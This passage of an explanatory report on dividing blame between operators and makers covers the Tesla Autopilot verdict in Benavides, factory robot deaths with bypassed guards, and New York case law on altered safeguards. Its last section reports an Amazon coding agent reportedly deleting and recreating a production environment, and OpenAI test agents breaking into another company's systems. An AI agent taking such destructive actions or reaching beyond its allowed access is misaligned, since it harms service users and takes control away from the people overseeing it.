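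The log showed that McGee had been inattentive for months. If a driver ignored repeated warnings to keep his hands on the wheel, Autopilot locked him out for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He could end a lockout by stopping and shifting into park and back into drive, and on average he was using Autopilot again after two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have triggered another.

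### Which claims reached the jury

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee had settled with them, so he was not a defendant at the trial. Tesla asked Judge Bloom for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. She had to read the disputed evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so allowing a claim to go to trial did not mean she thought it would win. In June 2025 she dismissed two of the four claims.

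The manufacturing defect claim failed because it required an error in making the particular car, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from what Tesla had intended. They asked Bloom to delay ruling on the claim, arguing that experts had not yet settled whether errors in AI software are manufacturing or design defects. She called the argument specious. If every car runs the same software, a complaint about how it behaves concerns the design.

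The negligent misrepresentation claim concerned what Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said about Autopilot. A company video stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Under Florida law, only the person who relied on the false statement can bring this claim. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla said, and they could not base the claim on McGee's reliance. The statements were still relevant at trial to what an ordinary buyer would expect the car to do.

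The failure-to-warn claim narrowly survived. Tesla argued that everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision. The jury would have to consider whether that danger was equally obvious, and Tesla's own publicity suggested that drivers could rely on Autopilot. She treated the display messages as instructions to hold the wheel rather than warnings, because they did not mention injury or death.

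The owner's manual covered both at length, and it told drivers not to use Autosteer where pedestrians might be present. McGee had never opened it. In Florida that usually defeats the claim, because a better warning would have gone unread too. Bloom allowed an exception when the manufacturer is to blame for the warning going unread. The manual was available on the car's touchscreen, and an expert for the plaintiffs said drivers had trouble reaching it. That testimony is weak support for the claim, because McGee later testified that he had not read the printed manuals of his other cars either.

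The design defect claim also survived, and it was the centre of the case.

### Why McGee was not the sole cause

Tesla argued that no change to Autopilot could matter legally because McGee alone had caused the crash. It could cite the plaintiffs' own experts, who agreed that an attentive driver would have avoided the Tahoe and that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to do so. Alan Moore, a crash reconstruction engineer, accepted that people run that stop sign without Autopilot and that McGee might have hit the Tahoe in an ordinary car. Mary Cummings, a specialist in autonomous system safety, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone.

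Bloom replied that under Florida law a defect need not be the only cause of an injury or even the main one. The plaintiffs had to show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor, but did not have to rule out every other way the crash could have happened. She found enough evidence for a jury in the log, McGee's belief that the car would stop, and the experts' opinion that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent.

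The plaintiffs also argued that McGee's conduct could be a superseding cause, relieving Tesla of liability, only if it was so "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" that fairness required that result. That standard was hard for Tesla to meet because its own software had recorded McGee's inattention 23 times.

The evidence of causation was still thinner than in the Uber case, where investigators had simulations and video of the operator's eyes. Cummings knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. Moore called his undocumented conversations with Tesla owners an "empirical study." Bloom agreed that the label was wrong but let him testify from experience, and left Tesla's lawyers to challenge his opinions before the jury. But she excluded his opinions on driver training and on Tesla's use of unfinished "beta" software, because he had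 not explained how he reached them.

### Three alleged defects and the accelerator

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because it could be used on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers poorly and did not brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla's response to all three claims was that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which is a much stronger defense against the third claim than against the other two.

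Tesla's manual said Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road had cross traffic, cyclists and no central divider, so it was outside Autopilot's operational design domain. The car could detect what class of road it was on, and the software already prevented drivers from engaging Autopilot if a door was open or a seat belt unfastened. Tesla's own expert admitted the company could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and had chosen not to. The NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash.

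With that restriction in place, McGee could still have driven at 62 mph, as Moore conceded, but he would have had to steer. Pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control but left Autosteer working, which let him keep his head down without drifting off the road. The override therefore does not rebut this claim. It remains uncertain whether McGee would have left the phone on the floor if he had had to steer. Many drivers who are steering still reach for a dropped phone, though they tend to look up sooner.

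The second claim concerned how the car monitored its driver, which was by measuring the turning force of his hands on the wheel. The NTSB had already called this a poor substitute for measuring attention. Tesla (2025), in its motion to overturn the verdict, argued that McGee was in control because the car had detected his hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. But he was looking at the floor at the time, so the reading is equally good proof that the sensor could not detect whether he was paying attention.

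Cummings said that driver-facing cameras were better at detecting disengagement. One might have detected McGee's, but it could only have alerted him, and it is unclear whether the alert would have come early enough. Moore thought that a strikeout should have disabled Autopilot for a week. That safeguard would have taken effect before McGee set off, so it does not depend on the last seconds before the crash, and his use of the accelerator is again irrelevant. Tesla objected that a different penalty would have changed the timing of all the earlier strikeouts, so nobody could know whether McGee would have been suspended on 25 April. Bloom found this persuasive but not decisive, because McGee would either have behaved better to keep Autopilot or have gone on misusing it and probably lost it. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a one-week suspension itself, which made it awkward for the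 company to argue that suspensions have no effect.

The third claim was that the car detected the hazards but did not respond. Cummings noted that it had detected the stop sign from 61 metres, or 200 feet. The layout that Tesla's expert used to recreate the crash puts the Tahoe about 140 feet beyond the sign, so the car was then about 340 feet, or 3.7 seconds, from the Tahoe. Hard braking stops a car from 62 mph in roughly 160 feet. If the car recognised the Tahoe as early as the sign, it had room to stop, and a driver alerted at that point could have stopped even after taking a second and a half to react.

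Tesla replied that the car was never meant to act on what it had detected. Its emergency braking was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. The detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and had no control over the brakes. Like Uber, Tesla also wanted to avoid false alarms, and it expected them if cars braked for everything beside or beyond the road. McGee was also pressing the accelerator. The parties disputed whether this had disabled emergency braking altogether, and Bloom left that question to the jury.

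How far the driver pressed the accelerator was relevant. In a fatal crash in Texas, a driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee never pressed it by more than 20%, and the parties agreed that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. Still, a car needs very high confidence that braking is right before it brakes while the driver is pressing the accelerator. The claim that the car should have sounded an alarm is easier to defend, because an alarm leaves the driver in control.

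### The verdict and the money

In August 2025, a jury in Miami found Tesla liable and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's family at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million.

| | Total losses | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
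| Together | $129 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |

Because Florida uses several liability, the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's $86.4 million from Tesla.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. The punitive damages were not reduced to 33% to account for McGee's share of the blame for the crash. Compensation covers a loss that several parties may have contributed to, while punitive damages punish one defendant for its own conduct and deter others.

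### Must a manufacturer design for reckless drivers?

Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. In its motion, Tesla described a driver who was speeding in the dark on a road he knew well and who kept his foot on the accelerator while feeling for a phone. He had stopped at the stop sign there dozens of times, always by braking himself. Tesla also argued that no car on sale anywhere in 2019 would have saved his victims. Its expert had run night-time tests in which 2019 cars from other manufacturers approached the side of a parked Tahoe at about 60 mph, and Tesla said that even the top-rated models could not have avoided the collision. At trial it challenged the plaintiffs to name a car that could have, and according to Tesla, they never tried.

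Tesla made a similar argument about the other two alleged defects, saying that if its design was defective, so was that of nearly every comparable car on the road. More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and by Tesla's count only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted it to certain roads. The restriction was there because Cadillac's system let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which Tesla's did not. Only four models used a camera to monitor the driver. The SAE's guidance let drivers decide when and where to use a Level 2 system.

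Tesla argued more broadly that any safety feature, including the seat belt, may embolden a few reckless people while it protects everyone else. If a manufacturer must pay whenever one of those few causes a crash, Tesla argued, it will be slower to introduce the next feature, and more people will die. Tesla said that this is why Florida law does not make manufacturers insurers against every misuse of their products.

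The plaintiffs answered that Tesla could easily have made a far less deadly car, even if not a perfect one. Manufacturers have to guard against foreseeable carelessness, and in the plaintiffs' view Autopilot not only failed to prevent McGee's carelessness but caused some of it, by steering well enough to make looking away feel safe and by penalizing him so lightly when he did. A Tesla survey in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. After the crash, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined strong control of the car with weak checks on the driver, and Tesla recalled the software in 2023.

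Florida's consumer-expectation test helped the plaintiffs. They had to show that an ordinary buyer would have expected the car to stop, but they did not have to identify a 2019 car that would have. Musk's statements in 2016 supported their case. He had said that the radar would detect any large, dense object and start braking, and that this probably worked better with Autopilot on. Tesla replied that he had also cautioned that Autopilot did not respond to stop signs, and that an ordinary consumer cannot expect a car to do what no car can do. Tesla also relied on a Florida statute about the state of the art, but that statute tells jurors to consider the state of the art and does not make it a complete defence.

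Tesla is right that a manufacturer cannot be responsible for every reckless driver. Its argument about innovation is strong against the braking claim, which would have required something that nobody had yet built. The argument is much weaker against the claim about roads, because Tesla could have kept Autopilot off Card Sound Road without inventing anything, and its manual already said that Autosteer was not meant to be used there. Tesla also had reason to expect misuse from McGee in particular. Its software had repeatedly detected that he had stopped paying attention, and each time it let him use Autopilot again within minutes.

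This weighing matters for the appeal because Tesla also argued that the jurors did not identify in their verdict which theory they accepted, and that a new trial is therefore required if any one theory fails. A court that found the braking claim legally insufficient might then order a retrial even if the other two were sound.

Tesla's other ground for a new trial was that the jury had heard evidence and arguments it should not have. The plaintiffs had accused the company of hiding data from McGee's car. Bloom had earlier found no bad faith, and during the trial she ruled that the accusation was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Cummings, a witness, afterwards told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Her impression does not prove what the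 jurors thought, but it describes the kind of harm Tesla said the evidence would do. The company also objected to Musk's predictions about future cars and to evidence of other crashes that it considered too different from this one.

In February 2026 Bloom refused Tesla's requests and left the whole verdict in place.

### The dispute over punitive damages

Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For carmakers, its courts require a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Tesla's best precedent was *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in February 2025. The court found that Autopilot was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Tesla argued that a federal court applying Florida law has to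 reach the same result on essentially the same facts.

Bloom had distinguished *Banner* before the trial. That case was at an earlier stage, and its record apparently contained nothing about what Tesla knew, what other manufacturers had achieved or whether Tesla could have fixed the problem. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs had evidence that the NTSB had recommended limiting Autopilot to suitable roads and that Tesla could have done so. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had disregarded human life in order to develop its product and increase its profits. Tesla responded that the main support for this view, including an NTSB report, had not held up at trial, so the plaintiffs' case was no stronger than the one in *Banner*.

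Tesla also disputed the size of the award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, so the cap depends on which compensatory figure is used. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the jury's punitive award, while three times Tesla's own share is about $128 million. Tesla argued for the lower cap and said that the US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages further, to no more than the compensation Tesla itself owes. It also called the compensation excessive, because the jury gave Angulo $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million, and proposed reducing total compensatory damages to $69 million.

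| If the courts | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the verdict alone | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Limit them to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Remove them | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
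| Remove them and cut total losses to $69 million | $22.8 million | $0 | $22.8 million |

Most of the money therefore depends on how courts judge Tesla's state of mind and read the cap, not on the 33%.

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and Tesla's supporters filed briefs in the summer of 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for business interests in court, filed on 9 July. The same day, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least apply the three-to-one cap, and argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek. Business, insurance and technology groups also asked for reversal, joining the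 U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

One of the supporters' arguments concerns the division of fault. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), its lawyer Jay DeSanto objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and then punished Tesla. But the jury was deciding two separate questions, how much each party contributed to the death and whether Tesla acted recklessly. A company that contributed a third of the cause can have acted recklessly even if the driver who contributed the rest made only an ordinary mistake. The foundation has a stronger argument that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to punish at all, which is the issue in *Banner*.

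Florida's legislature considered a bill that would limit the liability of companies that make driver assistance systems and allow punitive damages only in specified circumstances. The bill stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

### Two California cases

Tesla has also won at trial. In October 2023, a jury in Riverside, California, cleared the company over a 2019 crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, killing him and badly injuring his two passengers. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot had malfunctioned. Tesla answered that Lee had been drinking and that it was not clear Autopilot had been on. The jurors found, by nine votes to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect. Bloom later dismissed the same kind of claim in Florida. Manufacturing defects are much harder to prove than a flaw in the design shared by every car. The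 Florida plaintiffs also had indisputable evidence, from a log, that Autopilot was involved.

In the criminal case over a similar crash, prosecutors charged the driver but not Tesla. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people inside. Riad pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and in 2023 received two years' probation. As in Vasquez's case, the plea meant that no jury considered whether the car's design had made his inattention more likely. Even at a trial, the jury could have decided only whether Riad was guilty, not what percentage of the fault was Tesla's.

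## Factory robots and machines whose guards were bypassed

Courts had been dividing fault over bypassed factory safeguards for decades before they heard cases about driver assistance. Many of these safeguards are physical, such as a fence that keeps people away from a robot, or an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens a gate or cover. The operator is the worker, and the deployer is the employer. The manufacturer may be the company that made the robot or the one that assembled several robots into a production line. American law usually bars injured workers from suing their employer, so they mostly sue the manufacturer, even when the employer removed the guard.

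### Three deaths inside a robot's working area

On 25 January 1979, a one-ton robot that fetched parts from a storage rack killed Robert Williams, aged 25, at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The robot had been running slowly, and Williams reportedly climbed into the rack to get the parts by hand, according to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*. The robot's arm struck him in the head. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) write in *Robots Are Already Killing People* that he had been asked to climb in. This matters for blame because a worker who enters a machine on instruction has not chosen to take a shortcut.

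Williams's family sued Unit Handling Systems, the division of Litton Industries that made the robot. They claimed that it had no safety mechanisms and made no noise to alert workers. The jury deliberated for two and a half hours and ordered the manufacturer to pay $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. By the family's account, Williams had no safeguard to bypass, and the manufacturer was responsible for providing one. The verdict against Litton does not settle how far Ford, which controlled the plant and the work, was also at fault.

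Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, died in July 1981 after he went to inspect a malfunctioning robot. He climbed over the safety fence while the robot was still operational, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. Newspapers reported at the time that Japanese labour officials had found that opening the fence would have cut the robot's power. The safeguard therefore protected only people who entered through the opening. Urada chose to climb, but Kawasaki controlled the fence and could have made it harder to climb. Japan added rules on industrial robots to its workplace safety ordinance in 1983.

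In July 1984, a die-cast operator in the United States died in a robot cell with a similar weakness. The safety rail had an interlocked gate, but CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a 32-inch opening beside the gate and a 19-inch gap at the other end of the fence. Investigators could not tell whether he climbed the rail or walked through a gap. If he walked through, he did not defeat any safeguard, because whoever laid out the cell had left a way around the gate.

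Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died on 7 July 2015, and her death is much better documented. She worked at Ventra Ionia, a car parts plant in Michigan, on a line that made trailer hitches. Prodomax had designed and built the line using robots made by FANUC. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, Judge Jarbou (2021) describes how the line worked and what probably happened.

The line had six zones separated by retractable walls, which stayed partly lowered during production so that robots could pass parts across. To enter a zone, a technician pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped and its walls rose to keep out the robots on either side, which kept working. The technician then put a lock on the open door so that nobody could close it and restart the zone.

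That day, a robot in zone 150 reached over the wall into zone 140 to pick up a hitch. It failed to pull the hitch free and stopped, stretched across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150 and had to cross into zone 140 to guide the robot out of the way with a control panel. The procedure required her to leave, walk to the zone 140 door and shut down that zone too. Instead she climbed over the wall, which was only 37 inches higher than a platform in front of it. The wall would normally have risen when zone 150 shut down, but the stuck robot was lying on it.

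Zone 140 was still running. Its sensors were so sensitive that they could register a full fixture as empty if a part shifted by four millimetres. After Holbrook moved the robot, they apparently registered a fixture as empty, and a robot from zone 130 brought in another hitch and crushed her head.

State inspectors said a lockout device could have halted the machine when Holbrook entered, and proposed a $7,000 fine for her employer, according to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*. But a lock on the door of zone 150 would not have saved her, because she climbed into zone 140, which had to be shut down separately. Within hours of her death, the system was reprogrammed so that opening any one door shut down all the zones involved. If Prodomax's original program had done this, Holbrook could have survived despite breaking the same rule.

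The quick change is evidence that a safer design was feasible, though not that the original was unreasonable. Stopping several zones for every stuck part reduces production and gives workers a new reason to avoid opening the door.

### The suit over Holbrook's death

Holbrook's husband sued six companies but not her employer, according to Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death*. According to the case history in Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, one robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines had been involved, and the parties agreed to dismiss FANUC in June 2021. That left as defendants Prodomax and Flex-N-Gate, which had ordered the line and was an affiliate of her employer.

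Jarbou first had to decide whether the line's control program was a product. The husband argued that it was not, because he wanted to bring an ordinary negligence claim free of Michigan's cap on product liability damages. She ruled that the program was a component of the line and part of its design, so any claim about it had to be a product liability claim. That ruling ended the case against Flex-N-Gate, because both sides agreed that the company was neither the manufacturer nor a seller.

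Prodomax argued that it was not liable because Holbrook had misused the line. In Michigan, misuse protects a manufacturer only if it was not reasonably foreseeable, and a judge decides that question instead of a jury. Her husband accepted that climbing the wall was misuse. But Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were there to stop people from moving between zones this way. Jarbou concluded that the company had foreseen the misuse, even though nobody had reported a climber before.

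Jarbou let four product liability claims against Prodomax proceed but made no finding that it was at fault. The barrier became proof that Prodomax had expected people to climb, but foreseeability was only enough for the claims to proceed. The husband would still have to prove that the design was defective, and Jarbou allowed that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. The barrier would count in Prodomax's favour on that question, so her reasoning punishes a manufacturer for taking precautions less than it may seem to.

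### Lockout/tagout and why workers skip it

Lockout/tagout is the American rule for keeping a machine off while someone works inside it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued it in 1989. Employers must write a procedure for each machine, train workers in it and check that they follow it. A worker shuts the machine down, disconnects it from every energy source and puts a personal lock on each disconnecting switch, with a tag naming the person who applied it. The worker then releases any stored energy, such as air pressure or the weight of a raised arm, and tries to start the machine to confirm that it stays off. Normally only the person who put on a lock may remove it.

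A personal lock prevents an accident that an interlock may not, because an interlock can detect that a gate is closed but not that somebody is behind it. Michigan State University describes another robot death in Michigan, in which a technician had not put his lock on the key to an interlocked gate. Co-workers found him inside with the gate closed, the key inserted and the robot in automatic mode. If he had locked the key, nobody could have used it to restart the robot while he was there.

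Michigan's regulator cited that employer for repeat violations of the lockout rule. It also investigated the death of a worker, Scharenbroch, at Grand Rapids Plastics, where a colleague started a machine left in automatic mode. Inspectors concluded that the company had failed to enforce lockout and found 55 safety violations, nine of them "willful serious", according to Michigan Public (2015). The fine was the state's largest for a workplace death in ten years. In both cases the regulator treated a worker's failure to use a lock as evidence about the employer's conduct, because the rule makes employers responsible for ensuring that workers use locks. Lockout violations were still among the state's ten most frequent citations in fiscal 2025, according to Warner Norcross + Judd's *MIOSHA's FY 2025 Top 10 Citations Signal Strict Scrutiny*.

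Workers have practical reasons to skip lockout. Locking out a machine can take minutes, while clearing a jam can take seconds, and the shortcut seems safer each time someone takes it without getting hurt. Some jobs also require power. Holbrook could not have guided the stuck robot out of zone 140 with all its power cut. The federal rule exempts minor servicing that is routine, repetitive and integral to production, provided that workers have other effective protection. A technician may have to judge whether clearing a jam qualifies while the line is stopped. In HSE's terms, skipping lockout is often a violation, and the employer and the manufacturer largely determine how tempting it is.

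### How often robots kill and workers defeat guards

Larry Layne of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched American death records and found 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them, and in 78% a robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Nathan Sanders and colleagues (2024) searched federal reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents, 54 of them involving stationary robots. These reports cover amputations and hospital admissions, so we can't tell whether deaths are rising by comparing the two totals.

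Both counts probably miss cases. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* notes that robot injuries have no standard classification codes and that injury databases lack detail on how the injuries happened. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed robot accidents in Japan and found that the most common cause was people entering the robot's working area for maintenance or inspection, as Urada and Holbrook did.

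Bypassed guards are far more common than robot deaths. In a 2006 survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers, safety specialists estimated that workers had permanently or temporarily bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. That estimate is old and isn't specific to robots. But if it is roughly right, a manufacturer cannot plausibly call a bypassed guard extraordinary, and the substitution test will often point to the machine or the workplace rather than the operator.

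### Why injured workers sue the manufacturer

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of their lost wages without requiring proof of fault. In exchange, the employee generally gives up the right to sue the employer. The insurance does not cover pain and suffering, so a badly injured worker who wants full compensation has to sue someone else, usually the company that made the machine.

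The manufacturer may then try to recover part of the money from the employer. Since 1996, New York has allowed this only if the worker suffered a "grave injury", such as the loss of a hand, or if the employer had agreed in writing to contribute. If the employer does not have to pay, the manufacturer may have to pay for harm that resulted mostly from the employer's choices. If courts protect the manufacturer too, the worker may receive only the insurance benefits. Three New York decisions show how courts have dealt with this problem.

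### New York's rule on altered safeguards

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had been at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks when a moulding machine caught his hand in October 1971. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had fitted the machine with a gate over the moulds and an interlock that stopped it from running while the gate was open. But Plastic Jewel moulded beads onto a continuous nylon cord that could not pass through the closed gate, so the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. The machine still ran only with the gate closed, but a hand could now reach the moulds through the hole.

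Reed-Prentice knew about the practice. Its representatives had seen the same hole in earlier machines at the plant, and Plastic Jewel's manager had asked for a gate that would suit the work, but Reed-Prentice refused to change its design. A jury put 40% of the fault on Reed-Prentice and the rest on the employer, but New York's highest court dismissed the case. Chief Judge Cooke (1980), in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, held that a manufacturer must sell a machine that is safe at the time of sale. The manufacturer is not responsible if a buyer later destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Cooke acknowledged that workers' compensation might leave Robinson unable to sue anyone, but did not accept this as a reason to expand the manufacturer's duty.

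Judge Fuchsberg, dissenting, pointed out that the machine could not make Plastic Jewel's product unless somebody cut the gate. An expert had described two remedies for the $28,000 machine. Two widely spaced buttons that the operator had to hold down with both hands would cost $200, and a gate that opened vertically would cost $400 to $500. On these facts the dissent is more convincing, because a gate that blocks the work the buyer is known to do is hardly safe for its intended use. Cooke's rule does let a manufacturer know when it sells a machine whether it has met its duty, without having to monitor the machine for years afterwards.

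The second decision limits that protection. Pablo Lopez sued over a forklift whose overhead guard was attached but removable. There was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately designed the forklift for use without the guard. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals held that a jury had to decide whether the forklift was reasonably safe. Removing a guard that is made to come off differs from cutting open a gate, and making the guard removable may itself be the design defect.

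In Luis Liriano's case, New York's highest court ruled that a manufacturer can have a duty to warn even when the removal of a guard defeats a claim about the design. Liriano was 17, had recently immigrated and had worked at a New York meat shop for a week when a grinder caught his hand in 1993. The manufacturer, Hobart, had sold the grinder with a guard, which was removed after the shop acquired the grinder. No label warned against using the machine without a guard. The trial judge had dismissed Liriano's design claim. After the state court's ruling, the case returned to the federal courts.

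In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.*, Hobart argued that everybody knows meat grinders are dangerous. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit replied that a warning can also tell people about a safer alternative. A driver can see that a mountain road is steep but may not know about a flatter detour unless there is a sign. Likewise, a worker may see that a grinder is dangerous without knowing that a guard exists and that he can ask for it. The court upheld a verdict that put 5% of the fault on Hobart and 95% on the employer. A second jury had assigned one-third of the fault to Liriano, the injured worker. If the first split applies to the remaining two-thirds, Hobart's share was about 3% of the total.

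Taken together, the decisions require the manufacturer to show first that the machine, including its safeguard, was reasonably safe when sold. If it was, the design claim fails when a later alteration disabled the safeguard and caused the injury, even if the manufacturer expected the alteration. But the design claim can survive if the manufacturer built the machine to run without the safeguard. A separate claim for failure to warn may survive in either case.

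The rule also covers electrical safeguards. In a 2020 decision published by New York Courts, a manufacturer avoided liability because someone had altered a meat mixer after its sale and disabled the interlock that cut its power. The delivery robot case is closer to *Lopez* because the developer had provided a switch for turning the obstacle sensor off, though it would resemble *Robinson* if the operator had rewired the sensor.

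### Where the test is unclear

The hardest question is what makes a safeguard defective when sold. A farmer in western New York bought a machine for digging post holes, with a plastic shield over its rotating shaft. He sometimes drove the shield into the ground, and it kept breaking. After about four years he took it off. In 2004 the shaft caught a 16-year-old girl's jacket and severed her arm. A new shield would have cost $40 and taken no more than half an hour to fit. The jury put 67% of the fault on the companies that made and sold the digger, 30% on the farmer and 3% on the girl's stepfather, who was operating it.

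Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) upheld the verdict in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*. She distinguished the farmer, who had removed a shield that no longer worked, from an employer who cuts open a working gate. The manufacturer knew that the shield could touch the ground but had never tested whether it would survive the contact, so the jury could find that the shield was defective from the start. One judge dissented, arguing that an intact shield would have prevented the accident and that the farmer had ignored warnings on the machine. He also objected that the protection of *Robinson* is worthless if a manufacturer loses it whenever its design might have been negligent.

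The majority's distinction is sound when a guard breaks in ordinary use, but it is harder to apply when a sturdy guard makes the work slow or impossible. Plastic Jewel could not do its job with the gate in place, yet the court called the gate safe. A plaintiff today could argue that such a gate was defective from the start, but *Robinson* remains a strong precedent against that argument.

*Khusenov v. Prokraft Inc* (2024), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, shows how hard it still is to separate operator negligence from system fault. Butchers wanted the fixed guard off a meat grinder because it slowed them down, and a colleague spent 10 to 15 minutes removing it with an angle grinder. The machine later crushed an apprentice's arm. The apprentice's expert thought users were likely to remove the guard to reach the advertised processing speed, but had not measured how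 fast the machine could work with the guard on. The court upheld the exclusion of that opinion and the dismissal of the claim. Better measurements might have supported an argument that the guard was unsuitable when sold, although the court also repeated that a foreseeable alteration does not make the manufacturer liable.

The apprentice's warning claim also failed. The grinder had a label warning users not to operate it without the guard, and he testified that he knew his fingers would be cut off if they got too close. The ruling is hard to reconcile fully with *Liriano*, where knowing the danger did not necessarily mean knowing the safer way to work. The label and his months of experience make the outcome easier to defend, and the ruling does not bind later courts.

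### What the standards require of designers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) asks designers to consider why somebody would want to defeat a guard, a question that gets little attention in *Robinson*. ISO 12100, its general standard for machine safety, requires manufacturers to assess foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Its examples of misuse include carelessness, taking the easiest route through a task and pressure to keep a machine running. Designers must first remove hazards from the design, then add guards and other protective devices, and only then warn users about the risks that remain.

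Under ISO 14119, the designer of an interlock has to go through the tasks that people perform on the machine, including setting up, cleaning and clearing faults, and work out whether bypassing the interlock would make any of them easier. If so, the designer must first remove the incentive, for example by providing a slow-speed mode for work that people must do with the gate open. The designer then makes the interlock harder to defeat by mounting the switch out of reach, using fixings that are difficult to undo or adding a coded key that a spare magnet cannot replace. The standard covers defeat by hand or with readily available objects such as tape, wire and common tools, and does not require an interlock to withstand every determined attack.

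ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, has one part for robot makers and another for integrators, the companies that combine robots into working cells, as Prodomax did. The integrator has to assess foreseeable misuse of the whole cell, including during maintenance and fault clearing. For a line like the one at Ventra Ionia, that should include the case where a robot is stuck across a lowered wall and a technician who has to reach the other side might climb over because it is quicker than walking round to the door. The revision also spells out requirements for safety controls that the previous edition often left implicit, and adds cybersecurity requirements because unauthorised access to a robot's software can also disable its safeguards.

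These standards are not themselves laws, but an injured worker can use them to argue a case under New York's test. If a manufacturer never considered why users would bypass a guard, the worker can argue that the guard was already defective when the machine was sold.

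## When the company that built the AI agent also ran it: Amazon and OpenAI

In most of the factory cases, one company had built the machine and another employed the worker, so each could try to blame the other. In December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services went down while an Amazon engineer was using an AI agent the company had built. Seven months later, agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into another company's systems. In both incidents, the same company had developed and deployed the agents and employed the operators.

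### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

In July 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, launched Kiro, an agent that writes code and can carry out changes for its user. The following February, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an outage in December. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make some changes and the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources that the service ran on. Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the Financial Times report.

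| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | "User error": a role with the wrong permissions |
| Part played by AI | Central | A coincidence |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
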